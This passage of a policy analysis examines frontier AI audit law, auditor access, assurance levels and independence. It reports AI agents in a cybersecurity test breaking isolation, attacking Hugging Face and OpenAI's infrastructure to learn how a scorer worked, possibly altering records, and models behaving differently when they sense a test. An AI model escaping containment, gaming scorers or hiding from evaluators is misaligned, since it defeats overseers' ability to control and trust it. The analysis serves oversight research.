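The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, the gap is 0.15. The experiment used 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and allowed the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and for all but the smallest probes, more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property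 of the model's answers, which the probe already had access to.

In the second task, detection depended on access. A dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The probe had to detect these swaps across 1,500 small classifiers. Its score was the chance that it would rate a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given only the answers, the probe scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the layer nearest the answer a further 0.06 and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. Even full access therefore brought the average to only about 0.7, which left much of the cheating hard to detect.

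The third task used four language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. A hidden instruction told the model either to deceive the user or to be truthful, and the probe had to decide whether the reply was a lie. Access to one layer raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data made up for most of the missing access. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the layers, the probe scored 0.90, just below the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it reached 0.98. The pattern varied between models, though, and on Mistral's model the deeper layers continued to improve the score.

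The probes did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models fell to about chance, and access to the layers made detection slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the extra detail led the probes to learn the particular lies in the training set instead of lying in general.

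These experiments differ greatly from an audit of a frontier developer. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and learned from synthetic data. The researchers also had many correct answers to train their probes on, whereas an auditor looking for lies in a new model does not know in advance which replies are lies. Probe size is a rough proxy for computing power because it leaves out the computation needed to run a frontier model thousands of times. The study's charts show the best of the 64 runs for each combination, which makes the probes look better than they typically were, although the researchers note that better methods might get more out of the same access. The experiments did not vary access to documents, logs or interviews, which a compliance audit would mostly depend on.

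These doubts least affect the finding that the access an auditor needs depends on what it is trying to find out. A regulator that demanded white-box access for every audit would cause disputes over trade secrets even when the auditor had little use for that access.

### What the Illinois and federal clauses grant

Both laws use a general test, "reasonably necessary", rather than setting a level of access. This allows access to vary with the task but leaves room for dispute.

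| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | FRONTIER Act, section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor may examine | All "materials" reasonably necessary | Materials, records, personnel, systems and other information reasonably necessary | The same, expressly unredacted |
| Speed | Not stated | "Timely" | "Timely", on request |
| Reasons for security restrictions | Trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security, public safety | The same | Trade secrets and confidential business information |
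| Limit on those restrictions | None stated | None stated | Reasonable and narrowly tailored |
| Duty to report limits on access | None stated | None stated | Yes, if material |

The "materials" in the Illinois General Assembly's text include the unredacted versions of whatever the developer published under the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the auditor's right in the same terms. "Materials" plainly covers documents and logs, but it is less clear whether it covers an interview with an engineer or a session with the model. This matters because the Illinois auditor must assess whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real power, and an organisation chart is poor evidence of that.

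The federal bill avoids this difficulty by listing personnel and systems. None of the three clauses mentions computing power, but an IVO (the licensed verifier under section 5) might argue that access to a system is useless without enough computing power to run it.

The clauses also do not specify who decides what is necessary. In practice the developer decides first, because it controls access to its premises and systems. Under the federal bill the government could sue a developer that refused access, but the case could easily last longer than the six months between an IVO's reports. An auditor would often do better to describe the refusal in its report than to rely on a lawsuit.

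In Illinois and under section 4(c), the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor from keeping or removing materials, and require the review to take place on its own premises. An auditor that cannot copy a log may later be unable to show why it reached its conclusion. It is harder for a developer to stop an IVO from keeping copies, because section 5 of the bill, as published by the US House of Representatives, requires the IVO to keep the materials that support its report for at least five years. A complete ban on keeping copies would put the IVO in breach. The bill also lets the Under Secretary order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, but section 5 does not expressly require the developer to preserve the version of the model that the IVO tested.

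Only an IVO has to report material scope limitations, which are restrictions on what an auditor could examine that affect what its conclusion can support. The Illinois auditor and the federal compliance auditor must describe the "nature of the information reviewed", but either could meet that requirement by listing the documents it read, without mentioning any it requested and never received.

### How a gap should change the conclusion

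Financial auditors have a settled way of dealing with gaps in the evidence. If they have seen enough evidence, they give a clean opinion. If a gap matters but affects only one part of the accounts, they give a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for that part. If the gap could undermine the accounts as a whole, they give no opinion. An AI auditor could do the same.

Suppose a developer released four models in a year. Its framework requires it to give each model 200 tasks before release and to hold back any model that gives real help with a biological weapon on more than 10 of them. A schedule confirms that all the tests took place before release. The results for the first three models are complete and well below the limit, but a log file for the fourth is missing.

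If five of the fourth model's 200 tasks are missing from the file, and the model gave real help on three of the other 195, the auditor can still give a clean conclusion. Even if the model helped with all five missing tasks, the total would be eight, which would not change the conclusion. The auditor should still mention the gap.

Suppose the missing file covers ten tasks, and the fourth model gave real help on six of the other 190. The true total is between six and 16, so the model may have been over the limit when the developer released it. The auditor should issue a qualified conclusion that the developer complied, except that nobody can tell whether this model passed.

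The one missing file might instead be the log of who changed the stored results after the tests. Without that log or another copy of the results to check against, the auditor cannot rely on the figures for any of the four models. It should therefore give no conclusion, even though it has seen every test result.

An untested model can have the same effect. Suppose the developer lets an IVO examine four of its models but not a fifth, which is more capable than the rest and used only internally. Most of the danger probably lies in that fifth model. The IVO could report on the safeguards of each of the other four, but it should not conclude that the developer's safeguards as a whole are adequate.

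The reason for a gap also matters. If the developer never tested the fifth model, the auditor should report a breach of the framework. If the developer withheld a log after the auditor asked for it, the auditor has reason to trust the developer's other records less.

The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to describe the gaps in these examples, but it does not specify when a gap rules out a favourable finding. An IVO could find the safeguards adequate on the first page of its report and mention the fifth model in an annex. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments, and a rule on this point would fit there. Even without such a rule, IVOs have some reason to be careful, because they can lose their licences over unsafe models that they "verified", and an IVO has arguably not verified a model on which it gave no conclusion.

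### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented inspection of a frontier developer after a serious incident. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of AI agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to attack mostly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

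Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated over six days. Their seven agreed questions included which models took part, what the agents did and in what order, whether they worked together, and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI set the period covered, from 26 June to 13 July. The terms left out earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat.

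Within those terms, OpenAI gave the investigators generous access. They questioned nine of its researchers in some depth and received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI raised their usage limit for its models tenfold, to 400 million tokens (pieces of words) a minute, and gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity filter that had initially hindered their work.

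They could not query the main model, as Goyal and colleagues point out. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted afterwards. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just helped to break into another company. But the investigators could only read what the agents had done. They could not rerun the model with, say, a task that was possible to solve, to see whether it would still cheat. (Many of the original tasks were impossible, which seems to have pushed agents towards cheating.)

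The investigators also depended on OpenAI to select the evidence. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search mostly finds conduct that the searcher already suspects. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler rule, whether the agent had used the main message board. To check how complete this set was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that they had just over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

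As with the missing record of changes in the example above, the investigators could not rule out that the message board had been altered, though they thought this unlikely. Agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held the board by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July, so the agents might have changed or deleted messages first. The investigators had no transcripts from those days, when tampering would have been easiest, because they fell outside the agreed period.

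The volume of material was another problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read them and spot-checked the results. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR acknowledges that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and that the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. But METR also says a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the same time without AI help.

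An auditor that uses the developer's model to read the developer's records depends on the developer for both the records and the tool used to read them. Using another company's model would make the auditor more independent, but OpenAI would presumably object to sending its secrets to a competitor.

OpenAI redacted some context on how the research model was trained and used. It also limited the public report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version.

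The result is roughly what a qualified conclusion should look like. It is strong on what the agents did up to 13 July and identifies what is missing, but it cannot explain why the model behaved as it did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since set out what an explanation would take. Investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies dealt with the cause. METR expects this to require deep access and perhaps weeks or months.

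### Embedded evaluators and the promise of employee-like access

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed to giving assessors "employee-like access". In October METR said that outside researchers experimenting on unreleased models would ideally have the code and infrastructure available to an employee who studies similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. Mother Jones argues that the four agreements OpenAI announced in November fall well short of Altman's promise. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, and its account is openly hostile, but it quotes the announcements directly.

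| Assessor | What it gets | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | "Agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements", not defined further | A narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
| Apollo Research | Four months of work inside OpenAI | OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to, and may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Transluce | Access to models, safety documents and researchers | Only those that OpenAI approved in advance |
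| Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, including training runs | Not spelled out |

In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team.

Four months is a great improvement on six days. But "employee-like" access is vaguer than it sounds. Large companies do not let every employee see everything, so OpenAI could say that an approved list of models and documents is what many of its own staff have. However, an employee who notices something odd can usually ask a colleague in another team about it, while an assessor with a list of approved contacts has to ask OpenAI first and so reveal what they have noticed.

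Unlike the others, Goodfire will help to debug unwanted behaviour and improve the models, so it would be partly judging its own work if it later assessed them.

The Apollo contract also lets OpenAI cite intellectual property as a reason to withhold information. Under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, a trade secret justifies security restrictions and confidentiality, but the auditor can still see the material if it is reasonably necessary. An IVO could therefore study, under those restrictions, a relevant training method that Apollo might know about but never see.

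In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. This arrangement is harder to judge because the companies were still working out what Faculty's staff could see and how they would report, according to Reuters in October.

### Secrets, security and the replies

Anthropic and OpenAI have reason to fear that evaluators' staff will take secrets to a rival, because both companies are seeking enormous valuations that rest partly on those secrets. Charnock and colleagues also note that an evaluator can use a model's output probabilities to infer details of its size and design. An evaluator with access to the safety filters learns how to get past them, and that knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. A team that reviews several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how between them.

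Supporters of broader access for auditors argue that other industries routinely handle comparable risks. Companies screen and escort auditors, give them temporary accounts, record which files they open, and show them sensitive documents only in a room on site. Software can let an auditor run tests on a model's internals without receiving a copy of the model. Some newer tools, such as secure enclaves, which process data in a sealed environment, could protect both the developer's and the auditor's secrets, but they need to become more efficient and easier to use before they can work at scale.

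Some of these precautions can make audits harder. Charnock and colleagues include "least privilege", which limits evaluators to the information necessary for their role. That works for a planned test but poorly for an investigation, because investigators can't know in advance what they will need. The Hugging Face investigators discovered that their transcripts were incomplete only by working with them. An observer from the company, another measure Anthropic and OpenAI discussed, might catch a leak but would also hear every question an engineer answered. A ban on working for two developers at once would reduce the risk of leaks between rivals, but it would also make scarce evaluators less available and companies harder to compare.

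Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". She means that a company able to restrict access has leverage over what evaluators report, even without making a threat. A statutory right of access weakens that leverage only if the company cannot decide alone what counts as "reasonably necessary".

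Goyal and colleagues suggest a way to settle some of these disputes. They found that data and computing power can sometimes make up for missing access, so a developer that won't let an auditor inspect a model's layers might offer thousands more transcripts instead. The auditor would have lost little by accepting that trade in their lie-detection task, but the extra transcripts would have been worthless in the task with swapped responses. The auditor should therefore decide whether to accept the substitute, and its report should record what it asked for and what it received.

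## What the auditor judges, and how sure the judgement is

Even with every log and full use of the model, an auditor needs a standard for judging the developer. In Illinois, most of that standard comes from the developer's own framework. The standard in Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act is instead a comparison of a model's benefits with its risk of catastrophe, which nobody can yet measure with much precision.

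### Keeping promises and doing enough

In a compliance audit, the auditor decides whether the developer did what its framework or the law requires. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor decides whether the developer's measures are good enough, regardless of what its framework requires.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask each new model 20 multiple-choice questions about pathogens, and to hold back any model that gets all 20 right. It asks the questions before every release, keeps good records and releases a model that scored 19. A compliance auditor would find nothing wrong, but someone assessing adequacy would object that the questions test textbook knowledge, which is a poor guide to whether a model can help a person make a weapon, and that a score of 19 gives little reassurance.

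Another developer tests its models on 200 demanding tasks and has strong safeguards, but its framework requires two senior officers to approve each release, and only one approved the latest. An auditor might well report a material deviation even though the safeguards are good enough.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | "Substantially complied" | "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" |
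| Where it applies | Illinois SB 315; FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | FRONTIER Act, section 5 |
| Developer with the 20 questions | Passes | Fails |
| Developer with the missing approval | May fail | Passes |

Under the Illinois Act, a framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. An auditor could fault a framework that left out cybersecurity. The 20-question framework covers thresholds badly, but the Act gives the auditor no ground to fault it for that, because it does cover them. Another subject is how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before a release. An auditor may therefore have to check that the developer did the review, but not whether its conclusion was right.

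The federal bill would partly remedy this by requiring the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. These could rule out a 20-question test. But the auditor under section 4(c) would not check whether a framework meets them, so officials would have to spot a substandard one themselves. For developers that are large but not very large, the bill gives nobody outside government the job of judging whether their measures are good enough.

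An IVO, the licensed verifier under section 5, would judge both adequacy and conformance. The bill defines the IVO's assessment in terms of adequacy, but it also requires the developer's follow-up report to summarise the IVO's conclusions about "conformance" with the framework.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The bill text published by the US House of Representatives defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO must consider the probability and size of both the benefits and the risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) calls this standard the benchmark for IVO assessment.

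The simplest way to apply the test is to compare expected values. A model passes if

expected benefits > probability of a catastrophe × harm if it happens,

where the probability is the one that remains after the safeguards have done their work.

In an invented example, a model is expected to bring benefits worth $10 billion a year, and the IVO worries about a pandemic started with the model's help, which would do $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm equals the benefits when the yearly chance of the pandemic is 0.5 per cent.

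| Estimated yearly chance | Expected harm | Expected benefits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | $2 billion | $10 billion | Acceptable |
| 1 per cent | $20 billion | $10 billion | Not acceptable |

The tenfold difference between the two estimates reverses the verdict, and an IVO could easily be wrong by that much. Suppose it reached 0.1 per cent by multiplying three figures: a 10 per cent chance that a capable group tries to start a pandemic in a given year, a 5 per cent chance that the model gives it decisive help despite the safeguards, and a 20 per cent chance that the attempt then succeeds. If the true figures are 22, 11 and 43 per cent, each is only about twice the estimate, but the product is about 1 per cent. Testing the model mostly helps to estimate the second figure. For the other two, the IVO would depend on intelligence about terrorists and on the judgement of biologists.

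Experience would not quickly correct a mistake about the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The probability of ten years without one is about 99 per cent if the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, and still about 90 per cent if it is 1 per cent.

Regulators in better-understood fields face the same difficulty. *Uncertainty in the Cost-Effectiveness of Federal Air Quality Regulations* examines American rules on air pollution, a field in which researchers can study health effects in large populations. Within the paper's 90 per cent confidence interval, the rules could save no lives, or enough to justify their costs without counting any other benefit.

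The bill does not require an IVO to put dollar figures on anything. An IVO could write that the benefits are substantial and the risk is remote, but it would still be relying on a rough idea of how remote, which readers would find harder to challenge.

There is a good argument for weighing benefits at all. A rule that tolerated no risk would forbid every highly capable model, including one that might speed up the development of vaccines. But the bill's version of the test has some odd results:

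- A more valuable model may be more dangerous. If the benefits in the example were $100 billion a year, the model would pass even with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe.
- A developer can skip a cheap safeguard. Suppose the chance is 0.4 per cent and a $100 million filter would cut it to 0.04 per cent. The filter would reduce expected harm from $8 billion to $0.8 billion, an excellent bargain, but the model passes without it because $8 billion is less than $10 billion.
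- The test counts every kind of benefit but only catastrophic harm. Fraud spread over a million small incidents does not count against the model, while the revenue of honest businesses that use it presumably counts in its favour.

The bill also does not specify whose forecast of the benefits to use. The developer will have the most detailed forecast and a strong incentive to overstate the benefits.

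A better rule would also require the developer to have adopted every safeguard whose burden is small compared with the harm it would prevent. An IVO could often apply this requirement with more confidence than the main test, because it is easier to judge whether a filter blocks most dangerous requests than to estimate how many such requests would have led to a pandemic.

### Who fills in the standard

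In its licence application, the IVO itself proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use, and a procedure for prescribing remedies and checking that the developer carries them out. The Under Secretary may license the IVO only after finding "every element" of this plan adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses achieve acceptable levels of mitigation. Panels of experts on particular risks may advise on issuing and revoking licences.

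That finding is impossible to make if read literally, because a good plan can reveal that a model is dangerous but cannot ensure that the developer fixes it. The Under Secretary would presumably accept methods that are likely to detect a serious failure.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of "baking detailed technical standards into law". An agency can approve a new testing plan much faster than Congress can amend a statute. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the IVO model and campaigns for it, argues that the bill sets one public standard and lets competing verifiers improve their methods. Competition could also help because two IVOs with different tests are less likely to overlook the same danger.

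This argument is strong for choosing test methods but weak for deciding how much risk to accept. Verifiers may reasonably compete over how to test a model for biological knowledge, which is a technical question. But their expertise in testing does not help to decide how large a chance of mass death society should accept in return for $10 billion. In the worked example, one IVO might accept a chance of 0.1 per cent and another 1 per cent, both with approved plans. A developer that knew this could hire the IVO more likely to approve its model.

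A survey in a filing with California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, found that in other industries the regulator typically sets a baseline for tolerable risk first, and companies then add their own measures. The Under Secretary could do much the same through the minimum requirements for assessments, by setting a ceiling on the probability of a catastrophe, or at least a common way to estimate it, and leaving the tests to the IVOs. A ceiling would not make the probability easier to estimate, but IVOs would compare their estimates with the same number. It would also partly settle whether private bodies should be setting public standards.

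### How sure the auditor is

Assurance is the degree of confidence an auditor's conclusion gives its reader. It does not depend on how strict the standard is. An auditor could establish almost beyond doubt that the developer with the weak framework asked its 20 easy questions, but this would not make anyone safer. An IVO could also apply a demanding standard but give little assurance because it only looked hurriedly at a few documents.

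Auditors in other industries distinguish "limited" assurance from the stronger "reasonable" assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. Each level includes the access of those below it.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor works with | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
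| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, the model without its safeguards, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
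| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, records of how the company uses its computing power, authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

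The paper acknowledges that its cost figures are loose guesses. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 it considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year. It said AAL-3 and AAL-4 needed further research and might be ready in early and late 2027 respectively, if serious investment began soon. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. Their list of what each level would miss is more credible as a result, because it shows the limits of their own work.

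The difference between the first two levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, matters a good deal in practice. Suppose a developer claims that a model passed the company's tests before release. At AAL-1 the auditor would largely accept the company's account of those tests, though it might run a few others. At AAL-2 it would repeat a sample of them, read the record of the release decision and check that the model it examined is the one the public uses. Either audit could lead to the same written conclusion, that the developer "substantially complied".

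Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act specifies a level of assurance. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" (Levi and colleagues confirm that this wording is in the signed law), but frontier AI has no settled auditing standards. An Illinois auditor could therefore do fairly shallow work, and would have to describe its methods in the report but not say how confident it was. A one-line rule requiring the report to name its level of assurance, on this scale or a similar one, would help readers a great deal.

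Apollo Research's evaluators, who began work at OpenAI in November, are hard to place on the AAL scale. The four-month length of their engagement fits AAL-2, but that level also requires interviews with staff across the company, and OpenAI decides whom they may speak to.

### Right about the model, wrong about the company

Brundage and colleagues worry most about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the thing it examined but draws the wrong conclusion about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

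- The auditor examines the company's best-known model, while an internal one with more permissions and weaker controls poses more danger.
- The developer loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit, so the findings describe a system that no longer exists.
- Each part is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single conversation may still complete it in pieces when other software links many steps together.
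- The public service is secure, but the servers that store the model are not. A thief who copied the model could run it without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

Higher levels of assurance rule out more of these errors. At AAL-1 the auditor knowingly risks several of them, and its conclusion should cover only the system it examined.

The paper's survey of existing assessments, as of December 2025, found several weaknesses. The assessments concentrated on what models could do and covered little of how companies made decisions, controlled their platforms or dealt with risk. Most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Assessments were done once, and companies often updated their systems without inviting evaluators back. Published reports often left out the methods and sometimes the evaluator's name. Companies and evaluators seldom published a proper threat model (an account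 of who might misuse the model and how), so readers could not tell whether the tests matched the risks.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack and the November agreements gave evaluators more access than most had in 2025. But those agreements run for weeks or months and cover particular questions, so they fall well short of continuous assessment of a whole company.

### Whether the tests keep up with the models

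More access and more time help only if the tests measure the right thing, and in 2026 several researchers doubted that they do. Krywko's September article for Scientific American, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment in which Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work for an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical.

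A small effect matters when a result is close to a limit. The earlier example set a limit of ten dangerous answers in 200 tasks. A model that gives nine when the requests appear to come from a lab employee, but 12 when they appear to come from an ordinary user, would pass a test it should have failed.

The behaviour is also becoming harder to detect. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person they were talking to. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that this is "no longer visible" in newer models, and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

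Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argued that auditors must find ways to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt was less convinced by reviewing random samples of real conversations, because they do not reveal new problems before they happen. Steinhardt seems right about decisions to release a model, since there is no public use to sample until the release. Chiodo's approach would suit an IVO better after release, when the IVO has to notice that an earlier finding no longer holds.

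The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, acknowledges related problems. A test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. Small changes in a question's wording can change a model's results surprisingly often, and the same question can produce different answers on different days. There are no technical standards for these tests, so assessors design them differently and their results are hard to compare.

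The Forum also distinguishes between confirming a developer's tests and applying independent methods. To confirm a test, an assessor might rerun it or check that the results support the developer's conclusion. That could be enough for a compliance audit, where the framework already specifies the test. An IVO also needs independent methods, because carefully repeating a flawed test doesn't correct its result.

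Testing is still useful despite these limits. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon during a test, the auditor has found a real danger, whatever the test's other faults. Reassuring results are harder to rely on. The Forum warns reviewers against treating "absence of evidence as evidence of absence", and this warning is more pressing when a model may detect that it is being tested.

### What to report when the science cannot settle the question

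Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to include its assumptions and the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. One of their sample conclusions for AAL-1 gives the length of the evaluation and the kind of access, and reports only that the auditor "found no evidence" of a particular ability, which is a much weaker claim than that the model is safe.

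An adequacy report needs something further, because its reader wants to know which way the balance tips. For the model in the worked example, an honest IVO might write:

> The safeguards blocked every dangerous biological request in our tests of the released model. We could not rule out that the model recognised the tests. We put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at between 0.1 and 1 per cent. The benefits outweigh the risk only if that chance is below 0.5 per cent, and our evidence does not show whether it is. This finding lapses if the developer gives the model new tools.

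That paragraph gives an official the number on which the verdict depends, so the official can ask other experts about it. It also identifies a weakness in the tests that further work might fix. The report should distinguish this kind of uncertainty from a scope limitation, such as a withheld log, which the developer can remedy by handing the log over. If nobody knows how to test a model that recognises its testers, the developer cannot supply the answer, though it could still reduce the danger by restricting who may use the model.

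The FRONTIER Act is unclear about what should follow from such a finding. The safeguards must be "adequate to ensure" that benefits outweigh risk. Safeguards that might or might not achieve this arguably do not ensure it, and on that reading the IVO should find them inadequate. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which is sensible when the possible harm is a pandemic, but with today's methods many of the most capable models might fail. To avoid this result, an IVO could report only its best single estimate, without the range, but this would make the report less honest without making the model safer.

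The bill also leaves a gap when an IVO gives no verdict. The IVO must file a seven-day supplemental report only when something that it or the developer has already told the government no longer holds. Suppose an IVO reports in January that it cannot tell whether the safeguards are adequate, and recommends no remedies. In March it finds that they are inadequate. It has no favourable finding to withdraw and no remedies to revise, so unless the developer's statements have become false or the danger is imminent, it could wait until its next regular report in July. The drafters could close this gap by requiring a supplemental report whenever an IVO first concludes that safeguards are inadequate, whatever it reported before.

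## Who chooses, pays and disciplines the auditor

When a licensed verifier (IVO) reports that a developer's safeguards are inadequate, the report goes to the government and to the developer, which chose the IVO, pays its fee and can hire a different one next year. Under the Illinois law, developers will also choose and pay their yearly auditors. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both call for independence, but that term covers several protections, and a law can provide one without the others.

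### Four meanings of independence

An auditor has no financial stake in a developer if it gains nothing from the developer's success. An auditor that owns shares in the developer has a stake, and so does one that is paid only if its report is favourable.

An auditor with no stake in a developer may still depend on that developer for repeat business. A firm that earns half its income from one developer has good reason to keep that developer happy, even if the firm's fee is fixed.

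Self-review is a separate problem, because a consultant who wrote a developer's biological tests and later audits them is unlikely to report that they are too easy.

An auditor also needs to be free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. Even one that owns no shares in the company, has many other clients and has never worked for the company before might soften a report because the company could sue it or because its staff hope to get jobs there.

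Illinois's independence rules mainly concern financial ties. Under SB 315, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's results, according to Latham & Watkins. Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act has the same rules. The scope of "financial interest" is uncertain. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* interprets it as excluding any financial interest except payment for the audit, which might rule out a firm that also sells the developer consulting. Free computing credits, or donations from the developer's employees to a non-profit auditor, are harder to classify.

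California's AB 1405 is stricter about self-review. According to Mondaq, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. They may not take on an audit if any financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. According to a CalMatters digest written before the governor signed the bill, they also may not seek or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the state can refer the case to the Attorney General.

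From 2029, nobody in California may conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering. The final law defines a covered audit as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an audit of a framework seems to qualify, even though the state does not require such audits. An auditor who examines a San Francisco company's framework under the Illinois law might therefore have to register in California.

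Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act sets the broadest independence requirement but gives the least detail. An applicant for an IVO licence must report its sources of funding and show its independence "from the artificial intelligence industry", not just from one client. No IVO could meet that requirement if it were read literally, because the industry pays its fees. The regulations could instead limit how much of its income an IVO may earn from one developer. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that the bill would require roughly five companies to retain an IVO. An IVO with no other work would earn at least about a fifth of its income from its largest client. A limit below that would force it to find other work.

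The bill also allows some self-review, because an IVO assesses safeguards that its own recommendations helped to shape. The EU is stricter with notified bodies, the organisations it accredits to certify high-risk AI systems. Langenbucher (2026) notes in *AI Gatekeepers* that they may not offer consultancy that could conflict with their independence. Barring IVOs from recommending fixes would make their reports much less useful, but the Under Secretary could have a second IVO check whether the fixes worked.

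| Protection | SB 315 and FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No financial stake | Yes | Yes, if it would impair objectivity | Left mostly to regulations |
| No dependence on repeat business | No | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| No review of its own work | Conflicts must appear in the report, but no express ban | Yes | No express ban; the IVO assesses its own remedies |
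| Freedom to reach an unwelcome conclusion | Partly, through the rule on fees | Partly, through the rule on jobs | Partly, because the report goes straight to the government |

None of the three laws takes the choice of auditor away from the company.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether that choice matters comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial involving 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

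The researchers divided the plants at random into two groups of roughly equal size. Plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
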